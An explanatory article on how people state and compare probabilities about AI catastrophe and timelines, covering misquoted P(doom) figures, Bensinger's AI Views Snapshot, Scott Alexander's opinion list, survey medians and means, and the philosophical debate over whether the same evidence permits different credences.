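# Collecting and comparing probability estimates about AI risk and timelines with shared lists of statements

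## Why people publish probabilities about AI, and why the numbers are hard to compare

People who disagree about artificial intelligence often state their expectations as probabilities, such as a 10% chance of human extinction or a 50% chance that machines will outdo the best human scientists by 2035. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public have all given such figures. Two figures with the same name often refer to different events. Several groups have therefore written statement templates, which are fixed lists of statements that different people answer in the same format so that readers can compare the answers.

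### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three posts. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

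These are three different claims. Coxon gave a deadline of roughly 2030 but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, or at least a lower bound, and a deadline in 2036. Marks gave no probability and described a broader event than extinction. The first Axios story opened by combining them into one warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade".

Fortune (2026) kept Hubinger's event, number and deadline, but other retellings did not. The headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added the words "without proper safeguards", which aren't in Hubinger's quoted sentence. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with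 Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon.

Shendruk (2026), a careful critic, argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that nobody should take such figures seriously. She first quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly, but a few lines later misstates it as "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030".

### Credences and P(doom)

Hubinger's figure is a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a statement as a measure of how strongly they believe it. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% thinks a dry day is nine times as likely as a wet one, and should be willing to pay about $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. A person can have a credence without having counted anything. This is Shendruk's main complaint, that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign", and the way to assess it is to compare forecasts with what happened.

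Some people who publish these probabilities say themselves that the numbers are rough. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He published them to communicate what he believed, and didn't claim that they came from a calibrated model.

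Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, if they give a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should happen. A single forecast can't show calibration. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by September 2036, and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, that outcome will barely help to tell who judged better, because one gave survival a 90% chance and the other 99%.

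One reason to publish probabilities is that people mean different things by phrases such as "very unlikely". The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends ranges instead for this reason. Another reason is that numbers can start a conversation. The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* points out that most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried the researchers are; an honest number shows them, and asking for someone else's number makes it easier to ask "why?". But the same LessWrong post quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who refused to give an interviewer a figure, partly because he wasn't confident in any answer and partly because he thought routine requests for quick guesses make the guesses look more important than they are.

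Interviewers usually ask for someone's P(doom), an informal name for their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term uses ordinary probability notation, but "doom" is not a defined event. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 LessWrong comment. It stayed within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, dislikes the term, though many people assume he coined it. He has compared its social role to that of an astrological sign, and he complains that most people who are asked for a P(doom) have never had the basic calibration training they would need to answer meaningfully.

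### What a bare number leaves open

Four things are missing from "my P(doom) is 10%": the event, the deadline, the condition, and whose opinion went into the number.

Published values of P(doom) don't all refer to the same event. Shendruk defines P(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists above 0% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 10–30% for Elon Musk, above 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and above 95% for Yudkowsky. But the 25% that Amodei gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. If humanity permanently loses control over its own future, whether or not people survive, the outcome is called disempowerment.

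Christiano's own estimates show how much difference this makes. In April 2023 he gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future in that same period. A month earlier, the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) had listed him at 10–20%, in a list that ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Other lists have him at 50%. Each of these listed figures is close to one of his estimates, but for different events. The confusion continued in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has "extinction" in its title but quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is disempowerment and not necessarily extinction.

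A comment under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gives an invented example in which Alice says her P(doom) is 90% and Bob says his is 5%. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts disempowerment as doom. They seem to disagree about what will happen, though they mostly agree, so they never get to their real disagreement, which is that Bob considers disempowerment an acceptable tradeoff.

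**The deadline.** Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, and Shendruk's "by 2030" ends at most four years and four months after his post. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Going the other way, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by 2036 if the risk continued at the same rate. So the restatement roughly doubles the claim. (Hubinger didn't say how he spreads the risk over the years, and someone who expects the danger to arrive late would put even less of it before 2030.)

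The gap can be much larger with longer deadlines. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the things people mean by P(doom), and remarks that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means *ever*. Someone could consistently give a tiny probability for 2030 and a large one for 2100 if they think that today's language models will never reach human-level ability, but that whatever does reach it will be very hard to control.

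**The condition.** A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within ten years, and a 25% chance that it kills everyone if so. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, the unconditional figure is

$$0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10.$$

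A second person thinks superintelligence is 10% likely in that time but certain to be fatal, and so also arrives at 10%. The two agree on the total but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how likely it is to be fatal. One could change their mind after reading about the pace of AI progress, and the other after reading about alignment.

Real answers have this structure too. When Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, gave 20% in 2023, his inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. A reporter who quoted only the second input would more than double his estimate. Maxwell's "without proper safeguards" does the reverse, presenting Hubinger's overall estimate of 10% as a conditional one. If Hubinger had meant 10% only for a world without safeguards, and thought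 there was a 50% chance that effective ones would arrive, his overall figure would have been 5%. GDN Online reported that he described the risk from existing models as low and said he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself, but that explains where he thinks the danger lies and doesn't make his 10% conditional.

Yudkowsky's first objection to P(doom) concerns this point. He wants the probability of doom *given* some course of action. The LessWrong post about his objections suggests at least separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall risk, because how hard the problem is and how competent humanity is are different questions. One sceptical reply argues that developers will be using other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure may greatly overstate the danger, and that people will keep quoting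 it as a forecast. That worry seems fair, given what happened to Hubinger's sentence within a day or so.

**Estimates differ in whose opinions they include.** A person can report what their own reasoning suggests, or what they believe after giving weight to the disagreement of other informed people. In 2024, Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own reasoning and at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Axios and Scribner repeat the lower figure. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports an "inside view" of 42.22% as well as the 17.42% in its title. Robins's headline figure a year earlier was 3.38%, and Robins now thinks that a mistaken method of adjusting the inside view had cut that estimate by more than a factor of ten. Readers who saw only the two headline figures would probably have thought that the news about AI had got much worse.

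### What a shared list is for

A one-word question leaves all of this to the person answering, so the obvious remedy is to write these details into the question and to ask more than one. Rob Bensinger made this case in *AI Views Snapshots* (December 2023). He complained that arguments about AI risk on Twitter tended to be about which tribe a person belonged to, such as "doomers" or "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. He wanted more concrete claims and probabilities and fewer slogans, and he offered a form to fill in as a start.

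People hope that publishing probabilities will show where they disagree. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a P(doom) of 12% in 2025, far below Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. Buterin also gave at least 9% to extinction by 2050, so extinction within 25 years makes up at least three quarters of his total. Christiano gave 20% to most humans dying, which is a broader event than extinction, so the corresponding share of his total is at most 43%. Buterin's total is lower, but he thinks that if things go wrong, everybody will probably die soon. This comparison is rough because the two men used different events and deadlines. A shared list of statements would have let readers compare their estimates directly.

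Four instruments of this kind come up repeatedly in what follows:

- The AI Views Snapshot is Bensinger's form, a one-page statement template that people fill in and post publicly.
- The AI Impacts survey, formally the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, goes out to authors at leading AI conferences.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a 2022 exercise in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) estimated catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another.
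- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned in repeated waves since 2025.

Large surveys add another ambiguity because many answers have to be summarized as one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, almost entirely because of one person. The mean was also well above the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as what AI researchers think. A summary figure also doesn't show how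 far apart the answers are. In the XPT, the highest group median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 4.75%, among general experts on existential risk, while individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, according to Shendruk.

More questions also take more effort to answer. The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's objections mentions Bensinger's form with approval, but says it is too complex for gauging opinion except in an occasional, fairly demanding survey. Most conversations have room for only a question or two, which is probably why people still use P(doom) despite many requests to drop it.

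## The AI Views Snapshot, a one-page list of statements

Bensinger published the Snapshot on LessWrong on 13 December 2023, after posting it on Twitter. In a post quoted shortly before in the newsletter *AI #41*, he complained that half of the people who hear the word "doomer" think it means a P(doom) above about 5%, and the other half think it means one above about 95%. Many people are at 20% or 40%, so only half of their readers consider them doomers.

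The form is a single image with twelve statements, and Bensinger also shared it as a Google Drawing. He linked to his own completed copy, but warned people not to open it before filling in theirs if they didn't want his numbers to influence them. He said he had left out many important questions, but thought the form was good enough to start a conversation. He encouraged people on Twitter to post their own copies, or similar images with other questions, so that readers could see what those people actually believed.

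### The statements and two sets of answers

Most of the statements are about STEM+ AI, meaning AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each statement has a probability scale, and a key at the top of the image shows how to mark it. Respondents mark their own probability and the probabilities they think a "reasonable and informed" person could hold.

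The table lists shortened versions of the statements, with answers from two people who explained theirs in writing. One is Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The other, a LessWrong user who thinks alignment is very easy, wrote out an answer to every statement and later replaced the text with a completed sheet.

| Statement | Audrey Tang | The alignment optimist |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility and dates** | | |
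| STEM+ AI is physically impossible | No | Under 1% |
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 | About 99% | Defers to another writer's model |
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2100 | About 1% | Defers to the same model |
| **Disempowerment** | | |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will be able to disempower humanity | Yes | Towards the lower end of 1–50% |
| Within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will disempower humanity | No | Under 1% |
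| The first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months | Not discussed | Almost certainly under 1% |
| **Value of an AI-only future** | | |
| If AI wipes out humanity and colonizes the universe, the future will be at least as good as if humanity had survived | No | Any probability is reasonable |
| **Alignment** | | |
| With enough technical knowledge, humanity could build vastly superhuman AI that reliably does a lot of good | Yes | Over 99% |
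| Researchers will solve enough of alignment that nobody ever builds world-endangering AI | Yes, roughly | Over 99% |
| **Research, policy and governments** | | |
| Technical research does more than policy work to prevent AI catastrophes | About equal | Under 50% |
| Governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably | Yes | 10–90% |
| **Cost of never building it** | | |
| Never building STEM+ AI would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy | Not discussed | Somewhere from far below 1% to 40% |

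(Tang's two dates look contradictory, but Tang expects human scientists to improve so much that AI no longer beats them.)

Both people would probably have given a low number if asked for a P(doom), but the sheet shows that their reasons differ. Tang thinks AIs will be able to disempower humanity but won't do it. The optimist doubts that they will be able to within ten years, because of regulation and the short time.

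This difference bears on another of Bensinger's claims. He had posted a chart of opinions about AI in which one corner was almost empty. *AI #41* took the chart to mean that people who expect AI to be safe mostly do so because they don't think it will become very powerful, and called this claim overstated but typically underrated. The Snapshot is a decent way to check the claim, since it has separate statements about ability and outcome. Someone in the empty corner would give a high answer on ability and a low one on outcome, as Tang did. One sheet can't show how common this combination is, but a few hundred would.

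A third respondent also dismissed the takeover statements, arguing that a STEM+ machine doesn't need goals of its own. But this person thought that never building STEM+ AI would be a terrible loss. In their view, human medicine will never stop every way of dying, so without the AI everyone who ever lives will die early. The alignment optimist put at most 40% on the same statement, expecting humanity to get by if governments restricted AI severely. These two people would look alike on any list of P(doom) values, but the third respondent has a much stronger reason to oppose a ban.

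The sheets also started at least one of the conversations that Bensinger wanted. A reader who was more worried than Tang compared their answers and said they disagreed most about whether researchers would solve enough of alignment in time and whether governments would be reasonable. Tang replied that policymakers, labs and journalists were coordinating more, and that in Tang's experience of pandemics, governments wake up quickly after a specific harm occurs. Within about four messages, the reader had agreed that they were waking up, but thought they would have to do so much more to bring the risk below, say, 10%, and didn't expect that to happen soon enough.

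A reader also asked about Bensinger's own sheet, which put him at about 90% confidence that technical research was *less* useful than policy work. The reader found this worrying from someone at an organization known for technical alignment research, and asked whether he thought that time was too short or that the whole field was unlikely to succeed, which the estimate alone doesn't show.

Sometimes the answers are so far apart that a conversation may be hard to start. The alignment optimist could imagine a reasonable person giving at most 10% to disempowerment within ten years of STEM+ AI. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, said in 2023 that doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were being "very unreasonable". Kokotajlo was talking about "doom", not the Snapshot's statement,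 so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the optimist and Kokotajlo would probably each have considered the other's view unreasonable.

### Tools for filling in and comparing sheets

An image is easy to post but awkward to fill in, and a program can't easily read the answers from it. Tetraspace, another member of the community, made a web version, which Bensinger added to his post. Another reader made a spreadsheet with one tab for entering answers and another for displaying them for a screenshot. That reader then added a comparison between recorded answers and planned to collect the sheets people had already posted on X, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The comparison seems to me the most useful of these tools, because without it a reader has to put ten pictures side by side to compare ten people.

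Other changes were smaller. One respondent recoloured the sheet so that the colours also differed in brightness, which people see more easily. Someone else made a black-and-white version to print and colour in at meetups. A reader who had zoomed in on a phone couldn't work out how to read the sheet at first, because the key at the top was out of view.

### What respondents found wrong with the statements

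Several respondents found faults in the statements. The easiest one to fix is in the first statement, where a respondent suggested changing "physically impossible" to "physically possible". With the original wording, anyone who is sure that STEM+ AI is coming has to give a very low probability on the first line and high probabilities on the next two. Tang made the same change in a written summary without mentioning it. The positive wording would also make mistakes easier to see, because the probability that STEM+ AI appears by 2035 can't be higher than the probability that it appears by 2100, which can't be higher than the probability that it is possible at all.

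The statement that AIs will be *able* to disempower humanity "within 10 years" could mean at some point in the ten years or at the end of them. Suppose AIs could take over in year three but don't, and by year eight they have helped humans build defences that make a takeover impossible. The statement is then true only in the first sense. The respondent who raised this was thinking of a realistic case in which AI provides the defences or humans enhance their own abilities.

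People also disagreed about what "able" includes. One respondent planned to give a low probability because they thought an AI would need persuasiveness and a drive for power as well as scientific ability. A drive for power is a motive rather than an ability, so it belongs under the next statement, about whether AIs *will* disempower humanity. Another respondent thought AIs could only become able to disempower humanity if humans first made some catastrophically bad choices, so their answer depends on a forecast of human behaviour as well as on how capable the AI is.

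One respondent asked whether "disempowerment" includes a takeover by an aligned AI that then creates "an at-least-okay utopia". An optimist who expects AI to end up running everything well should answer close to 100% if a benign takeover counts and close to 0% if it doesn't. Pessimists expect few benign takeovers, so the definition would hardly change their answers.

Another respondent gave a checkable definition, in which humanity remains in power as long as most human governments still collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy goes towards ends that specific humans want. Disempowerment means that this stops being true because of AI. The respondent also mentioned a stricter definition, in which humans are in power only if they mostly use their abilities to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and remarked that humanity has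 never been in power by this standard.

The three-month statement has a different problem because it combines speed with outcome. A respondent pointed out that it amounts to the probability that progress after STEM+ AI is very fast *and* that the AI is unaligned, and would have preferred to be asked for the probability of fast progress alone, or of fast progress assuming that the AI is unaligned. A single number doesn't show which part a respondent doubts. The alignment optimist answered "almost certainly" below 1%, both because society takes at least a decade to change that much and because alignment is easy. The respondent who thinks AI needn't have goals doubted that physics allows such rapid growth from a human level of technology. Somebody objected that an AI needn't grow explosively, since it only has to win a war. The reply was that a war would cut the supply lines for advanced chips,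 and equipment failure would then destroy the AI. This exchange was about speed and military power, and nobody needed to address whether the AI would want to fight.

Readers can recover part of the missing information by comparing two lines. If someone gives 20% to disempowerment within ten years and 5% to the three-month version, they think a takeover in that decade would have about a one-in-four chance of being very fast. This is approximate because the three-month statement is about the first STEM+ AI alone, while the ten-year statement is about AIs in general. The comparison also doesn't show how fast they expect progress to be if the AI is friendly.

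The statement about an AI-only future is probably the worst of the twelve. One respondent illustrated the problem by supposing that each future can only turn out mediocre or great. The chance of a great outcome is 1% for the AI-only future and 40% for the human one, which leaves 99% and 60% for a mediocre outcome. What is the probability that the AI-only future is at least as good? If "as good" means that it has to be great, the answer is 1%. If it means that the AI-only future at least equals whatever the human future would have turned out to be, and the two are independent, the answer is

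$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.604,$$

because a mediocre AI-only future is no worse than a mediocre human one. And if the comparison is between the average quality of the two futures, the AI-only one is definitely worse and the answer is 0%. The person in the example has no doubts about any of the underlying probabilities, but could honestly answer 0%, 1% or 60%.

It's also unclear what humanity is supposed to have survived. One respondent took it to mean the dangers of AI specifically, so humanity could still die out later from something else. People can also disagree about what makes a future good even when they agree on what will happen, and no future event could settle that disagreement. A commenter described, without endorsing, an argument that our descendants in a few centuries will share so little with us that replacing them with AIs would lose nothing we value now. Someone who accepts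 this should answer near 100%, while another respondent found the obvious reading almost tautologically bad.

Tang's answer that technical research and policy work are about equally useful shows another limit of the form. Respondents give the probability that research is *more* useful. Someone sure that the two are equally useful should answer 0%, but would probably be tempted to mark 50%, as would someone who has no idea which is better.

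Respondents thought a few statements were missing. The biggest gap is whether STEM+ AI will have goals, the subject of several of the longest arguments under the post. One side said that STEM+ machines would in practice either seek power already or soon lead to machines that do. The other said that customers would prefer reliable tools without long-term memory or plans. One reader wanted a statement about whom the AI is aligned *to*. Another had noticed that people who aren't worried usually expect far more investment in safety before AI becomes dangerous, and proposed a statement that, unlike most of the original twelve, has a date and something to count: the number of full-time technical safety researchers will grow tenfold by 2030.

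### Two of the statements, rewritten

Most of these faults are fixable, at the price of longer statements. The statement about ability could become:

> Suppose someone builds STEM+ AI. At some point in the next ten years, AIs will be capable of taking permanent control of the world, even if every major government tries to stop them.

The phrase "at some point" makes the timing clear, so a later defence no longer changes the answer. Respondents don't have to guess whether the AIs would want control or what they would do with it, so the possibility of a benign takeover doesn't complicate the answer.

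The three-month statement needs to become two:

> Suppose someone builds STEM+ AI. Within three months, AIs will be capable of taking permanent control of the world, even if every major government tries to stop them.

> Suppose AIs become capable of this within three months. They will take control in that time, against the wishes of most people.

The first is about speed and the second is about what the AIs do. Someone who answers 30% and 10% thinks there is a 3% chance of a hostile takeover within three months, which seems close to what the original statement was meant to measure. The phrase "against the wishes of most people" excludes a takeover that the public welcomes, but it includes one in which an AI seizes power over everyone's objections and then governs well. A respondent who thinks that case shouldn't count would need another clause.

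If all twelve statements grew like this, the form would no longer fit on one page, and Bensinger deliberately kept it simple for Twitter. I think the two rewrites are worth the space because people argue mostly about disempowerment. The statement on governments being "generally reasonable" is just as vague, but it worked well enough in the exchange with Tang, where the two people could ask each other what they meant.

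### Scott Alexander's longer list

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took almost the opposite approach in *My AI Opinions* (2026), a list of several thousand words. He wrote it after what he called a minor spat with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, so that he could refer people to one place. He defines most of his milestones before giving a number, then gives arguments on both sides.

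*My AI Opinions* defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. He separately gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years before AI actually does half of those jobs. People who say AI will soon be able to do most office work and people who say most offices will barely change for years could therefore both be agreeing with him.

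He also defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In a footnote, he adds that the AI must be able to survive afterwards, so it must be able to keep producing power and running data centres. He thinks there is a 50% chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI. His statement is close to the Snapshot's statement about ability, but it avoids the problem with "within 10 years" because humans by definition can't recover from a point of no return.

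The reasons are especially useful where a number alone would mislead. Alexander's P(doom) is 20%, and he thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He notes that if a pause removed the risk completely, he ought to lower his figure to perhaps 12%, which is 60% of 20%. He doesn't, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and partly because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger. He says his real figures are probably a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it if a pause might happen, and that he rounds both to 20%. He adds that he may be attached to the number because it doesn't sound too high or too low.

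Careful definitions don't remove every ambiguity, though. Alexander gives 20% to the first AIs past the point of no return wanting to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, for instance by serving a regime with abhorrent values. If the 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, the total is

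$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.44.$$

If he meant an additional 30 percentage points, the chance of a permanently ruined future is 50%. The first reading seems more natural, but either way the chance is more than twice the 20% he calls his P(doom).

The larger difficulty is comparing Alexander's estimates with other people's. He defines AGI by the ability to handle 90% of office jobs, while the Snapshot's 2035 statement is about STEM+ AI, which would outdo the best scientists. A system might reach either threshold first, so his list doesn't show how he would answer the Snapshot's statement. A personal list also reflects the interests of the person who wrote it, and Alexander's includes a 66% chance that the coming technological upheaval is closely connected with the universe being a simulation.

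To make comparison possible, Alexander ended *My AI Opinions* with a link to a form where readers can give their own numbers for the same items. He promised to report the results in a few weeks and to think hard about anything where "all the smart people" disagreed with him. No results seem to have appeared so far. He also answered shared questions as one of 15 alignment researchers on a panel in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (July 2026). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum could answer the same polls in under five minutes, and the organizers planned to publish a comparison of the two groups. On the website Doom or Bloom, visitors can compare their views with those of dozens of public figures, including Alexander, Yudkowsky and Barack Obama.

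## One's own probability, what others could reasonably think, and what they will say

People who fill in the Snapshot give their own probability for each statement and mark a range they think is reasonable. In some other surveys, respondents predict what other people will answer. All of these answers are percentages about the same statement, so they are easy to mix up. In 2025 the organizers of LEAP mixed up two of them in their report.

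### Four answers to one statement

Suppose Ruth considers the Snapshot's statement that AIs will disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI. She works through the arguments and arrives at 50%. This is her independent impression, meaning what she would believe from her own reasoning before giving weight to others' disagreement.

She then learns that three colleagues have each arrived at 10%. She considers them as well informed as she is, and she can't find a mistake in their reasoning or in her own. So she gives half the weight to her own reasoning and half to theirs:

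$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%.$$

This is her all-things-considered view, and it's the number she should use if she has to make a bet or choose a career. (The weight of one half is arbitrary. If she thought her colleagues were more likely to be right than she was, she would move further.)

Her reasonable range is the set of probabilities she thinks a reasonable and informed person could hold. She puts it at 5% to 70%. Her colleagues' estimates fall within it, but she thinks anyone at 0.1% or 99% must have missed something.

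Finally, someone asks Ruth to predict what her colleagues will write on their own sheets. If they report their independent impressions, the answer is 10%. But they may have treated her reasoning as she treated theirs, and moved halfway towards the average of the other three people:

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times \frac{10\% + 10\% + 50\%}{3} \approx 17\%.$$

Ruth can therefore honestly answer 50%, 30%, "5% to 70%" or 17%, depending on what the organizers want to know.

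The independent impressions are more useful for finding out where the four people disagree, because they span 40 percentage points while the all-things-considered views span only 13. The mean is 20% for both, but the median rises from 10% for the independent impressions to 17% for the all-things-considered views, even though nobody has heard a new argument about AI.

Uneven deference makes this worse. Suppose that Ruth is famous, so she stays at 50% while her three colleagues each move halfway towards her and report 30%. The mean is now 35%, and Ruth's reasoning has five eighths of the weight in it instead of a quarter. Someone reading the results would see four fairly similar estimates and probably wouldn't realize that they mostly reflect one expert's reasoning.

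On the Snapshot, people can mark either their independent impression or their all-things-considered view as their own probability, and readers can't tell which they chose. The choice matters a lot for someone like Hinton, whose independent impression is above 50% and whose all-things-considered view is 10–20%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses "all-things-considered" in a second sense, for forecasts that don't assume any particular speed of AI progress. In this sense it means the opposite of "conditional", and a person could give such a forecast without considering anyone else's opinion.

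### What a reasonable range measures

The alignment optimist put the probability of disempowerment within ten years of STEM+ AI at under 1%. They were confident that 10% was wrong but could see a reasonable person holding that estimate, and they could see no way for a reasonable person to go higher. This answer could mean at least three things.

The range could express tolerance, meaning that the optimist would happily argue with someone who puts the probability of disempowerment at 10% but would give up on someone who puts it at 60%. In that case, the range is about people and how they reason, and has no bearing on how likely disempowerment is.

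It could instead express how strong the evidence is. A person might give 50% to heads both for an ordinary coin and for a bent one that nobody has tossed. Any informed person should be very close to 50% for the ordinary coin. For the bent coin, one sensible person might think the bend favours heads and say 70%, while another says 30%. The reasonable range is much wider for the bent coin because there is so little evidence about it.

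Or the range could express doubt about oneself. If a reasonable person could believe 10%, then perhaps that person is right. But in that case, the optimist's own number should already take this into account. Suppose the optimist's reasoning supports 0.5%, and they think there is a chance $w$ that the person at 10% has judged the evidence better. Averaging the two gives

$$0.5\% \times (1-w) + 10\% \times w.$$

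This stays below 1% only if $w$ is below about 5%. So the optimist can't have much doubt of this kind, which fits the remark about being confident that 10% is wrong. Tolerance seems the best reading, at least for this respondent.

The same person marked much wider ranges for other statements. They thought a reasonable person could put the probability that researchers will solve enough of alignment anywhere from 50% to 99%. They considered every probability reasonable for the statement about an AI-only future, probably as much because of its ambiguous wording as because of the evidence.

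Comparing ranges can also reveal an assumption that readers may want to question. According to the optimist, a reasonable person may give 50% to alignment failing badly enough that somebody eventually builds world-endangering AI, but at most 10% to disempowerment within ten years of STEM+ AI. If disempowerment requires such a failure, that person must think at most about one failure in five leads to disempowerment in that time. This could be true, since the failure might come much later, and the optimist expects regulation to slow things down.

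Surveys contain other ranges that look similar. In LEAP, experts forecast the percentage of US work hours that would involve help from generative AI in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 18%. Each expert also gave a low figure, with a 25% chance that the true value would be below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the true value would be above it. The median low figure was 9% and the median high figure was 28%. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, almost the same range.

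But 9–28% describes how unsure a typical expert was about the outcome, and 9–30% describes how much the experts disagreed. The two can vary independently, since experts who are each very sure can still disagree widely. Neither range shows which answers the experts would have called reasonable.

Asking people directly is probably the best way to learn how much they doubt their own forecasts. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked people when AI would have experiences of its own, and then how confident they were in their forecasts, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The median was 51% among AI researchers and 52% among the US public, close to the point the survey labelled "somewhat confident". A reader can't convert these answers into a range of probabilities, but the respondents were clearly judging their own forecasts, not other people's.

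### Can the same evidence support different credences?

The idea of a reasonable range raises an old dispute in philosophy about whether two people with exactly the same evidence must end up with the same credence if neither makes a mistake.

Philosophers call the view that reasonable people with the same evidence must agree "uniqueness", and the view that they can disagree "permissivism". Roger White defends uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He imagines a juror who thinks the evidence in a trial permits either believing that the defendant is guilty or believing that the defendant is innocent. Instead of studying the evidence, the juror could take a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so the juror would seem to lose nothing by taking the pill. But this is plainly a terrible way to reach a verdict, so White concludes that the evidence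 can't have permitted both beliefs.

Miriam Schoenfield replies in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people have different standards for going from evidence to belief, and that more than one set of standards can be rational. People also think their own standards tend to lead to true beliefs. A juror who trusts their own standards has a reason to refuse the pill, because it may produce a belief those standards don't support. The juror can still accept that somebody with other standards would rationally reach a different verdict.

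Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013), uses William James's idea that wanting to believe true things can conflict with wanting to avoid believing false ones. Someone who cares more about avoiding mistakes will wait for more evidence before believing anything. Two people who balance these goals differently can therefore respond differently to the same evidence without either seeming irrational. Kelly separates this from the claim that a single person could rationally respond either way. White's pill example is most persuasive against that second claim, whereas a reasonable range is about what other people could think.

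Kelly's argument fits all-or-nothing belief better than probabilities, because a person who answers 5% hasn't had to choose between believing in disempowerment and withholding belief. Schoenfield's argument applies more easily to probabilities. Two people could read the same books and end up at 2% and 20% because one gives more weight to the long record of failed predictions of catastrophe and the other to a detailed argument about how an AI would behave. It isn't clear whether there is a correct way to weigh these two kinds of evidence against each other, but people who argue about AI usually talk as though the other side had made a mistake.

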